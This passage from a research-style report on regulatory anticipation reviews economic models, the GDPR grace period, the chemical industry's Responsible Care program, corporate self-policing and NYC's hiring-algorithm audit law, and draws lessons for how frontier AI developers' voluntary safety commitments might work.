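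The experiments probably overstate the effect somewhat. People read a short description of what companies had agreed to do, whereas in a real dispute activists would attack a weak pledge and journalists would check whether companies had kept it. Opinions about packaging may also be easier to shift than opinions about catastrophic risks. Still, if AI follows the same pattern, a modest pledge by every frontier developer would reduce demand for a law more than one developer's strict framework. Developers who wanted to prevent a law would then have good reason to agree on whatever text the most reluctant of them would sign, so their documents would converge on weak commitments.

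### When one company moves first

A single company may be able to weaken a rule even after regulators have decided to write one. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, modeled two competing firms, one with a higher-quality product, whose government is about to set a minimum quality standard. "Quality" can include environmental performance. In their model, if the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the government acts, the government sets a weaker standard and society ends up worse off.

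*Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the standard's effects without early commitment. Both firms raise their quality, lower their prices and sell more. Society gains, but the industry's profits fall because the products become more alike and the firms compete harder on price. The quality leader would therefore prefer a weak standard. Early commitment probably helps the leader get one because a strict standard normally pushes the leader to improve too, and the government has less to gain from being strict once the leader's quality is fixed.

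Lyon and Maxwell worked on both models, yet forestalling regulation can benefit everyone in the first and harms society in the second. The results differ mainly because self-regulation replaces an expensive lobbying fight that produces a weak law in the first model, but a standard that a regulator sets for the good of society in the second. Whether forestalling an AI law is harmful therefore depends a lot on how good the law would have been. Lutz and colleagues also warn that long delays between a legislature's decision to regulate and the rules taking effect give companies time to commit first. The EU's general-purpose AI rules have a similar gap, since they already apply but still have no official standards.

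Some companies act early to encourage a strict rule rather than prevent one, because the rule would hurt their competitors more. Lyon gave the example of the chemical company DuPont in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). DuPont developed CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, but by the 1970s its patents had expired and profit margins were fairly low. In 1987, the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to protect the ozone layer, called for CFC production to fall by half by 1999. After new evidence of ozone damage in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. In 1990, governments tightened the agreement to require a complete phase-out by 2000.

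DuPont was well ahead in producing alternatives to CFCs, so it gained more than anyone else from the stricter rule. Its promise also signaled to governments that replacing CFCs was affordable, which they might not have believed from a lobbyist. Lyon thinks the environmental benefits in this case probably outweighed any loss of competition. But a regulator that mainly wants to help a domestic company could use the same kind of signal to justify a rule that shuts out competitors and does little for the environment.

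Lyon contrasts DuPont with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which companies created together partly to head off government intervention. Roughly, a whole industry acting together suggests that it is trying to prevent a rule, while a company acting alone may be inviting one. There are exceptions, such as the quality leader in the model of Lutz and colleagues, which acts alone but isn't inviting a rule. How the company would fare under a strict rule is a better guide to its motive. DuPont could sell customers a replacement, while the quality leader would lose much of what set its product apart.

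Either motive could have produced the cuts in toxic emissions. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied the EPA's program for the same 17 chemicals, listed deterring environmental lobbying and raising rivals' costs among the possible reasons for voluntary reductions. Maxwell and colleagues exclude raising rivals' costs from their model by assuming that all firms are identical, which frontier developers clearly are not. A developer that already pays for outside audits would lose less from a law requiring them than a competitor that had never hired an auditor. It might therefore support such a law out of self-interest, concern about AI risks, or both.

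### Collective restraint and competition law

Maxwell and colleagues think competition authorities should let firms coordinate their voluntary abatement. Without coordination, each firm would prefer that the others pay to forestall regulation. Firms can sometimes still forestall it if each knows the effort will fail without its contribution, but this works in fewer situations. In the model, consumers benefit when firms succeed in forestalling regulation, so prosecuting firms for this kind of collusion would make consumers worse off.

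AI companies face the same problem. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down in favor of stronger safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

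Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the four companies in federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country, and they argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable. They object to the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own. They say a competitive market allows for responsibility and genuine progress. Maxwell and colleagues would instead expect competing companies to each hold back less than they would if the others were sure to do the same.

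But their model only partly supports the companies. Its firms coordinate on pollution but still compete over how much they sell. An agreement among AI developers to run the same tests or protect their model weights equally well would be similar. An agreement to release new capabilities more slowly restricts the product itself, which is closer to what competition law normally forbids. A dangerous model can also harm people who have never bought a subscription, so the plaintiffs' losses are only part of what society would gain or lose from a slowdown.

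The companies' public statements may matter a good deal in court. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs built their complaint from such statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it generally allows companies to make similar decisions independently. The court may therefore have to decide whether executives who endorsed one another's statements had made an agreement. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. A company could make that promise on its own, but the plaintiffs could point to it as a sign of coordination.

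Amodei wanted the US government to mediate or at least enable safety talks between companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Miller, a lawyer at V&E and author of *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared testing methods or warnings about security flaws. It would be less reassuring for an agreement on the pace of AI development,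 since private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what regulators advise. A US waiver would not settle the matter abroad either, and Constantin noted that Europe has nobody to ask for one.

The plaintiffs also say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to develop regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US antitrust law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, even for rules that would limit competition. If courts take a strict view of voluntary slowdowns, developers that want everyone to slow down will have more reason to lobby for a law than to try to make one unnecessary.

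## What companies changed before the GDPR took effect

The GDPR offers a natural test of how companies use a grace period. EU legislators adopted it in April 2016, but it applied only from May 25, 2018, so companies had two years to prepare for rules that were already published. Higher fines gave them good reason to prepare. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) note in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that the maximum fine for a privacy violation had previously been between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country. The GDPR raised it to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

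Companies did not know how regulators and courts would interpret the GDPR. For example, the law covers a website outside the EU if it targets people inside, but it was hard to tell what counted as targeting. Many websites also include tools from other companies, such as Facebook's Like button, and in 2018 their owners had to guess whether they were responsible for the data these tools processed. The EU's highest court ruled in July 2019, more than a year after the law took effect, that a website with the Like button shared responsibility with Facebook for some of the data processing.

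Most of the evidence comes from websites, because researchers can load the same page repeatedly and record what it displays and which other companies it contacts.

### Privacy policies and cookie notices

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, started with the 500 most visited websites in each of the 28 EU countries. Many sites were on several countries' lists, so this came to 6,759 different domains. They checked these about once a month from January 2018 and used Internet Archive copies for 2016 and 2017. To see whether a privacy policy had changed, they divided the number of sentences two versions shared by the number of distinct sentences in the two combined. A score of 1 would mean nothing had changed. If a policy of 100 sentences gained 25 and lost none, it would score 100/125, or 0.8.

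The share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% in January to 84.5% just after May 25. It rose most where policies had been less common, as on Latvian domains, where it went from 46.8% to 73.8%. German domains had little room to rise because 98.8% already had a policy.

About half of the websites updated their policies in the month before the GDPR took effect, and more than 60% had made no changes in 2016 or 2017. Another 118 sites that had not updated their policies since early 2016 did so in June, after the law took effect. The share of sites with a policy then rose by only about one more percentage point by the fall.

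Policies also grew longer, from an average of 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 in late May. About 60% of that growth came before the last two months, so some companies started early. The 2016 figure is less reliable, though, because the Internet Archive had copies of fewer than half the policies.

Much of the new text described people's rights, such as the right to have their data erased. The share of policies that mentioned "legitimate interest" rose from 7% to 19.2%, while the share that mentioned consent barely changed. Legitimate interest is a legal ground for processing personal data without consent if the company's reasons outweigh the person's interest in privacy. Some companies may therefore have used their new policies to justify what they were already doing.

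Cookie notices spread faster than privacy policies. A cookie is a small file that a website, or another company whose tools it uses, stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognize the visitor later. The share of sites with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% in January to 62.1% in May. On Irish domains, it rose from 17.3% to 87.5%.

EU law had required consent for most cookies since 2009, so a site that put up its first notice in May 2018 was complying late with that rule as well as preparing for the GDPR. The GDPR brought much larger fines and a demanding definition of consent as a free, specific and informed choice. The late rush suggests that many companies did not act on the earlier rule until they faced a credible penalty.

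Many of the notices did not offer a real choice. Some only announced that the site used cookies, and others had a single button marked "OK". Most sites relied on visitors to opt out, and Degeling and colleagues found only 37 that asked for explicit consent before setting cookies. Seventy-three sites had a cookie notice but no privacy policy.

Part of the problem was technical. The researchers tested 28 common software tools for displaying cookie consent notices. For security reasons, browsers don't let a website delete another company's cookies. If a visitor withdraws consent, the website can only ask that company to remove its cookies, and some companies provide no way to ask. Site owners could also decide for themselves which cookies were "strictly necessary" and therefore didn't need consent. A major US television network put Google's advertising and analytics cookies in that category.

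These problems outlasted the first few months. In *Cookie Banners and Privacy Policies*, Kretschmer, Pennekamp and Wehrle (2021) reviewed the research published up to February 2021. They linked the GDPR to an increase of nearly 40% in cookie notices and about 60% in the volume of privacy policies, but found no strong evidence that it had reduced online tracking. Websites more often gave people a way to refuse, but regularly made it needlessly complicated to use.

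### Trackers

If companies had changed their operations early, their websites should have started contacting fewer outside companies before May 2018. Peukert and colleagues looked for this decline in data on 110,706 website hosts (roughly, individual sites) from May 2017 to November 2018. On average, each home page contacted 15.6 third-party domains as it loaded, such as those of advertising networks, audience-measurement services and video players. Any of these contacts can reveal something about the visitor, and those that set cookies are designed to recognize the visitor's browser.

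The number kept rising until the GDPR applied, then suddenly dropped. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, a 2020 working paper by Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, estimates the drop at 8.1% for sites aimed at EU audiences and 2.4% for other sites. It found no sign of an earlier change. The published version also accounts for where a website's owner is based, which changes the estimates somewhat.

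| Website's owner | Main audience | Change in third-party domains | Change in third-party domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | −2.2% | −3.1% |

These changes were fairly small. For an EU site with an EU audience, 7.6% is about one third-party domain out of 15. The total also started rising again almost immediately. By November, sites with owners outside the EU had returned to or passed their level just before the GDPR, and the working paper projected that sites for EU audiences would take 22 months to return to their earlier level. Third-party cookies, the technology most clearly subject to the law, did not rebound in the same way on the sites it covered, so their decline was the most lasting change.

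In the working paper, Peukert and colleagues argue that websites did not act sooner because they had no reason to change their operations before the law applied, especially if this would have cost them revenue from personal data, such as income from targeted advertising. This is a plausible interpretation, but they did not measure that revenue. The published version adds that websites had not made significant changes when legislators adopted the law in April 2016 either.

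In the published version, the last data from before the deadline are from May 1 and the first from after it are from June 1, so a site that removed its trackers on May 20 would look the same as one that removed them on May 26. Companies may also have started work before a sudden drop, since they had to decide which trackers to remove, and the data show only when the trackers disappeared.

Degeling and colleagues found even less change. The websites they studied used an average of 3.5 tracking services in January, and that average had not changed significantly by June. The average number of third-party cookies stayed at about 5.4. However, 146 sites stopped using advertising or tracking services, and 37 stopped tracking people before they consented.

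The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Peukert and colleagues measured a drop below a rising trend, while a comparison of January with June includes spring growth, which could have hidden much of the drop. Peukert and colleagues also found that most of the change came from less popular websites, and Degeling and colleagues studied popular ones. But popularity cannot be the whole explanation, because a 2020 study by Garrett Johnson and others covered only the top sites in each country and still found a 15% fall in third-party requests.

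News websites rely heavily on outside companies. The Reuters Institute's *Changes in Third-Party Content on European News Websites after GDPR* compared more than 200 of these sites in April and July 2018. The number of third-party cookies per page fell by 22%, but the number of third parties per page only fell from 41 to 40. Cookies fell by 45% on British news sites and by 6% on German ones, which had used relatively few to begin with.

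The software that collected these figures never clicked on a consent notice. A site that used to set its cookies immediately and now waits for the visitor to click "accept" would therefore show a large fall in cookies, even if most visitors click and end up with as many as before. Asking first gives people more control over their data, but it may not reduce tracking much. Degeling and colleagues' cookie counts have the same problem because they cover only the cookies that sites set by default.

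The Reuters Institute also suggested that the GDPR had prompted some "housecleaning". Websites accumulate old code, and the new law gave their owners a reason to check what they still needed. The share of news sites using AddThis, a tool for sharing articles, fell from 20% to 10%. If owners mostly removed tools that no longer earned them anything, they could reduce their legal risk at little cost.

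Other events may have contributed to the changes. In March 2018, news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Peukert and colleagues found that websites contacted Facebook somewhat less after that, but the drop was much larger when the GDPR took effect. In the working paper, they also examined 57 piracy sites, which had little reason to obey any law. The estimated change on those sites was −2.8% and not statistically significant. But that is about the same size as the change on ordinary sites outside the EU, and the sample is too small to rule out a real change.

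### Websites outside the law's reach

The GDPR did not apply to websites based outside the EU that served people outside it. These websites still cut their third-party domains by an estimated 2.2%, which resembles anticipatory compliance.

Peukert and colleagues offer three explanations. Running one version of a website for the whole world can be cheaper than running two. Companies may also have expected their own countries to copy the GDPR, or wanted to be ready to enter the EU market later.

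The working paper gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. Companies with separate sites for different countries reduced third-party domains by about 2% on their non-EU sites and by about 8 percentage points more on their EU sites, so they were apparently willing to run two versions. The other two explanations don't fit the timing well, since a company preparing for a future law at home, or for a later move into Europe, had no particular reason to act in late May 2018. Some owners may have been unsure whether the GDPR covered them.

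By October, the number of third-party domains setting cookies on these sites had returned to its earlier level. In a review of economic research on the GDPR, Johnson (2024) does report that some global firms extended their compliance efforts worldwide, which benefited people outside the EU. But the web data suggest that this spillover can fade quickly where no law requires the change.

### Google's growing share

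Websites dropped some suppliers more than others. Peukert and colleagues estimate that the number of websites contacting Google's services fell by about 2.4%, but Google's share of the market for web technology rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. In analytics, which measures how people use a site, its share rose by 1.4 points from about 39%. The Reuters Institute found a similar pattern on news sites, where Google was on 97% of sites in April and 96% in July, while the advertising company Oath fell from 57% to 44%.

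Although Google gained elsewhere, its share of video and audio players fell by about a percentage point, and overall concentration, measured as the sum of all firms' squared market shares, rose by only 1.7%. Still, large suppliers had some clear advantages. A website that might be liable for its supplier's mistakes may feel safer with a company that can afford a long legal dispute. Google also has so many users that it can ask most people for consent directly, and a single request can cover many of its products.

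This probably makes companies' practices more alike, because more companies rely on the same supplier. But it also means that fewer companies hold more of the data, which the law was not intended to cause.

### Work inside companies

Before a company can delete someone's data or tell them what it holds, it has to find the data, which may be in old databases, email accounts or filing cabinets. Web crawlers can't detect this work, so the evidence for it comes from surveys, mostly by organizations with an interest in the subject.

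The IAPP's *Preparing for the GDPR* (2016), a survey of 244 privacy professionals, found that more than 90% of their organizations had already begun to prepare. But the IAPP recruited respondents through its own newsletter, so companies with nobody working on privacy were unlikely to take part.

In a survey by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 59% of respondents named data discovery and mapping as their biggest worry in preparing for the GDPR. In the IAPP's annual survey of privacy professionals, the share who said their teams were responsible for data inventories and mapping rose from 48% in 2016 to 55% in 2017 and 68% in 2018 (IAPP, 2018). Some of this increase may reflect a change in who answered, because the share of respondents from the EU rose by 15 percentage points from 2017 to 2018.

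The 2018 survey, which the consulting firm EY sponsored, covered 550 in-house privacy professionals. It also found that companies took on an average of 2.8 full-time and 2.5 part-time employees just for the GDPR. The average privacy program grew from 6.8 to 10 full-time employees in a year, but the median stayed at two, so most of the growth was at companies with large teams.

The GDPR also requires some organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who oversees how they handle personal data. Among companies the law covered, 89% in the EU and 67% in the US had appointed one in response. Nearly half of the companies that appointed an officer said they did so because the role was valuable, even though the law did not require it.

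Companies kept spending on GDPR compliance after the deadline. On average, they had spent $1.3 million in the previous year and expected to spend another $1.8 million. About three-quarters of those subject to the law had to adapt their products or services. 76% of respondents said the GDPR had motivated their company to delete data, although we don't know how much of the deletion happened before May 2018.

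### How ready companies were

Capgemini's *Seizing the GDPR Advantage* (2018) surveyed 1,000 executives in March and April 2018. Of these, 85% said their organization would need more than three months to be completely ready, which meant missing the deadline, and 26% said it would need more than nine. For 31%, the only purpose of their GDPR program was to comply by the deadline.

Capgemini is a consulting firm, so it had some interest in portraying companies as unprepared. The same survey found that about half of the organizations expected to be at least largely compliant in time, which is much less alarming than the 85% figure. Research Live's *Majority of companies unlikely to be GDPR compliant in time* (2018) reports that the survey covered only organizations with revenue of more than $1 billion. It therefore provides little evidence about small companies, which had less data to sort through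 but also fewer people to do it.

After the deadline, 44% of the companies in the IAPP's 2018 survey that were subject to the law rated their compliance at 8 or more out of 10, while 19% of respondents thought they would never be fully compliant. The following year, IAPP's *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019) reported the 9% figure from a survey of 370 professionals. A company that rates itself 8 out of 10 may well say that it isn't fully compliant, so the lower figure doesn't mean that compliance fell sharply.

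Companies' self-ratings are a poor measure of compliance. In 2018, 53% of US respondents gave their company at least 8 out of 10, compared with 38% in the EU, even though EU respondents reported taking more steps in nearly every category. The IAPP wondered whether EU respondents better understood how complex the law was. If so, a company could rate itself lower as it learned more.

### Documents before the deadline, revenue after it

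Companies generally changed their documents before the deadline but waited to change the operations that earned them money. They had expanded their privacy policies, hired staff and started data inventories by the time the law applied, but the number of third-party domains on their websites was still rising when last measured before the deadline.

This makes sense given the cost of acting early. Suppose a tracker earns a website €1,000 a day. Removing it a year before the deadline would cost €365,000 without avoiding any fines under the new law, and an engineer can probably remove it in an afternoon. A longer privacy policy costs some legal fees but no advertising revenue. Doing a data inventory early doesn't affect fines or revenue, but it can take many months, so a company has to start well before the deadline to finish on time.

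How long a change takes therefore matters as well as what it costs. A frontier AI developer can publish a safety framework or cancel a risky release quickly. Going by the GDPR, we should expect developers to publish frameworks well before a law applies, but to cancel risky releases only afterward, if at all. But a developer can't quickly secure its model weights against skilled thieves. If a law requires that by a fixed date, the developer has to start early even though the work is expensive.

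A site that published a new privacy policy but kept the same trackers was not necessarily decoupling policy from practice, since the policy may describe the trackers accurately. To find out, researchers would have to compare each policy's text with what the site does, rather than count words and trackers separately.

The web data also cover only a small part of what companies do. A bank's home page doesn't show who can open its customer files. Because the GDPR affected so many companies at once, it is hard to know what would have happened without it. Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, lists the lack of a suitable comparison group among the main difficulties in studying the law, along with uneven compliance and enforcement.

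For AI, this evidence applies best to laws in a grace period, such as Illinois's audit requirement, and less well to pending bills.

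## When written commitments change conduct

A company that kept trackers on its website until the GDPR applied may not have broken any promise in its privacy policy. Decoupling is worse, because the company promises one thing in its policy while its staff do another.

### How policy and practice drift apart

The best-known explanation of decoupling comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Their argument has roughly four steps:

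1. Outsiders often can't judge an organization's work directly, so they look for structures they recognize, such as a safety department. An organization with the right structures gets money and trust, and it is harder to accuse of negligence. A no-smoking sign helps protect a company from that charge whether or not anyone enforces it.
2. These structures follow general rules, but the work itself varies. A standard procedure may be slow or unsuitable in a particular case, and rules from different sources may conflict.
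3. Close inspection would put these mismatches on record and damage confidence in the organization, so managers avoid it. Outsiders often avoid it too, because accepting a credential is easier than checking the work.
4. Staff then work in whatever way seems practical, the formal structure stays in place, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

Suppose an AI developer's policy requires two weeks of safety tests for every new model, but its engineers release an update every few days. They may decide that updates don't count as new models. Nobody has lied, and the policy still looks strict, but most of what the company releases now goes untested.

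Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but quite different practices. They expected smaller gaps between structure and practice where outsiders can easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they would have more trouble showing that a high school had educated a student badly. Protection against rare AI catastrophes is similarly hard to judge.

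Decoupling isn't necessarily fraud, since employees may do careful work that the official procedure doesn't describe. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether it does more harm than good overall. Their paper presents a theory without new data, so it can't be used to estimate the gap between procedure and practice in any particular industry. Measuring that gap requires data on what companies actually do, which researchers have for the chemical industry.

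### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one careless company could damage the reputation of all. In October 1989, the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, the program that Lyon contrasted with DuPont's promise on CFCs, and required all its members to adopt it.

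The program had more than 100 management practices but did not require companies to cut pollution by any specific amount. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year and sent it to the association. By the time of the first major study, the association had not expelled any member for poor performance. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

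*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox 2000) covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. It used the emissions that federal law required manufacturers to report, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. It then compared each facility's emissions with the amount predicted for its size and type of product. Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program.

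Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly progress. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox found no sign in either test that the program helped.

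King and Lenox also found that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rose by less than 2. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the study period, so a member could have truthfully reported large cuts even if the program had caused none of them.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, which makes the program's effect hard to isolate. For example, those that expected trouble cutting pollution may have joined to get help, then improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution* by looking at pressure on a company's other plants. If local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, but its plant in Louisiana has no new local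 reason to pollute less. Changes in Louisiana that follow from this pressure should therefore reflect membership. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

An early draft of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no average reduction in pollution per employee. In some of its estimates, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher than that of equivalent plants. The published 2013 version covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of lost progress. The estimates vary too much to establish the exact size of the effect, but neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

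The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that the program did prevent accidents. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still have saved about $180 million a year.

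One likely reason the program reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mainly harm other people. Companies may have followed the program's advice where it served their interests and ignored it elsewhere. If AI developers behave similarly, voluntary frameworks will do more to prevent the theft of model weights than to prevent harm to people who have never dealt with the developer.

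The association later made the program stricter. It defended itself in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program required outside verification. From 2005, members needed outside certification. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certifiers may have mainly checked whether a company had a management system, which doesn't show how much the company pollutes.

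### Factories that promised to police themselves

Some companies do keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010) examined which US industrial facilities followed through after agreeing to monitor their own compliance and report any violations they found. An EPA policy made facilities that agreed to do this eligible for lower penalties. The study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, covered facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

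Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep it.

Toffel and Short found a similar divide in their earlier paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008). On average, facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this improvement among facilities with clean records, but none among those with worse records.

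Past offenders may have done worse because of two problems that a written commitment does not solve. Some probably made the promise only to reduce their penalties. Others may have meant it but lacked the skills to find and fix their own violations, since a facility that has struggled to maintain its equipment may also struggle to audit it.

Inspections and explicit threats both rely on fear of punishment, but only inspections helped. One possible reason is that an inspector can come back after a facility has made its promise, whereas a manager who promises in order to escape a threat may get what they want as soon as they sign. Short and Toffel emphasize motives, arguing that some kinds of enforcement support people's own sense that they ought to comply and others undermine it. Selection could also explain part of the result if regulators tended to threaten the facilities that were most reluctant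 to begin with.

These findings support only part of the idea that fear of regulation improves conduct. Maxwell and colleagues found that toxic emissions were lower in states where the threat of new rules was probably greater, but the public could also see each company's reported emissions. Short and Toffel's results suggest that fear works best when someone keeps checking. A company with an AI bill pending faces a threat of regulation but no inspections, which is less promising. The comparison is loose, because the Clean Air Act already bound the facilities Short and Toffel studied, and a bill threatens a whole industry at once. Still, it gives some reason to expect better conduct from AI developers once regulators can inspect them than while legislators are still debating.

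Regulators can also undermine the promises they encourage. Toffel and Short found that facilities with clean records got an "inspection holiday" after committing to police themselves. This let regulators spend more time on worse facilities, and the clean ones did improve. But if close monitoring helps companies keep their promises, a long holiday could gradually weaken those commitments. An economic model that Toffel and Short discuss predicts that companies will invest in compliance in return for fewer inspections, but it assumes that the regulator can see exactly how much they invest, which regulators of AI developers will rarely be able to do.

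### Two readings of vague privacy law

Companies that expect a law often don't know exactly what it will demand. Research on privacy suggests two quite different effects of this uncertainty.

In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. Critics considered US privacy law weak, incomplete and confusing, but these officers often did much more than it required. The main federal regulator could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without first listing them all, so companies could not rely on a checklist. They needed someone who could predict what customers and regulators would object to next, which gave privacy officers more influence.

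The researchers later extended their work to five countries: the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They told the law professor Daniel Solove that they had interviewed privacy officers, along with engineers and others at the same companies, regulators and other privacy practitioners. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2024) first appeared before the GDPR applied. According to the publisher's description, companies had the strongest privacy management in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, tended to set up compliance processes without making privacy part of their ordinary work.

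Ari Waldman, also a law professor, reached a much less favorable conclusion. Waldman interviewed engineers and other technologists who designed products, and lawyers who wrote privacy notices. The designers often had a narrow idea of privacy, such as giving users a notice or encrypting their data, and it barely affected their designs. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argued that vague legal duties let companies substitute paperwork for protection. Privacy staff and outside vendors turned these duties into forms, checklists and records, which then served as evidence that the company had protected people's privacy.

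Part of the disagreement probably comes from whom the researchers interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan began with the most respected privacy officers, who probably worked at companies that took privacy seriously and who had reason to describe their own influence favorably. Waldman spoke to people further from the top, who could say whether a policy had changed a product but might not know about disputes the privacy officer had won before the project reached them. Both accounts could be true of the same company if its privacy officer has real influence over policy but little over design. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict a similar split.

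The effect of a vague duty may also depend on enforcement. It gives a company reason to ask an expert what might go wrong when the regulator is active and hard to predict, but reason to produce documents when the regulator usually accepts them as proof. The comparison between countries can't settle this, because Germany and France differ in many ways besides the precision of their privacy laws. Researchers could test it better by following particular products through development at several companies and recording when the privacy officer's objections changed the design.

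At frontier AI developers, the team that writes a safety framework may not be the one training the model. Researchers could learn what the framework is meant to do by interviewing the head of safety, but they would also need to ask the engineers who train the model whether it had ever changed their plans.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them independently audited each year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants that they use the tool. However, the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do.

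In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used automated tools and others may have decided that a person still made the real decision. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, because in each case they find nothing posted. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

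The published audits may be misleading too. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In US employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it, rather than publish the result.

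Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers benefited from a different kind of discretion. They had to decide how to meet a broad duty, but their companies could not escape it by deciding it didn't apply. The engineers in the earlier example, who don't count updates as new models, have the New York kind of discretion. A framework that lets a developer decide which models the framework covers should therefore at least require the developer to publish each decision to exclude a model, with the reasons.

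### Signs that a commitment is working

Toffel and Short use the economics of signaling to explain how outsiders can tell whether a company means what it has written. In that theory, a signal separates serious companies from the rest only if it is "too costly to fake". Adopting a code of conduct demands little of a company, so outsiders learn little from it. Reporting its own violations to a regulator demands more, so they learn more. Three kinds of evidence could help in judging an AI developer's framework, although a company can fake some of them more easily than others.

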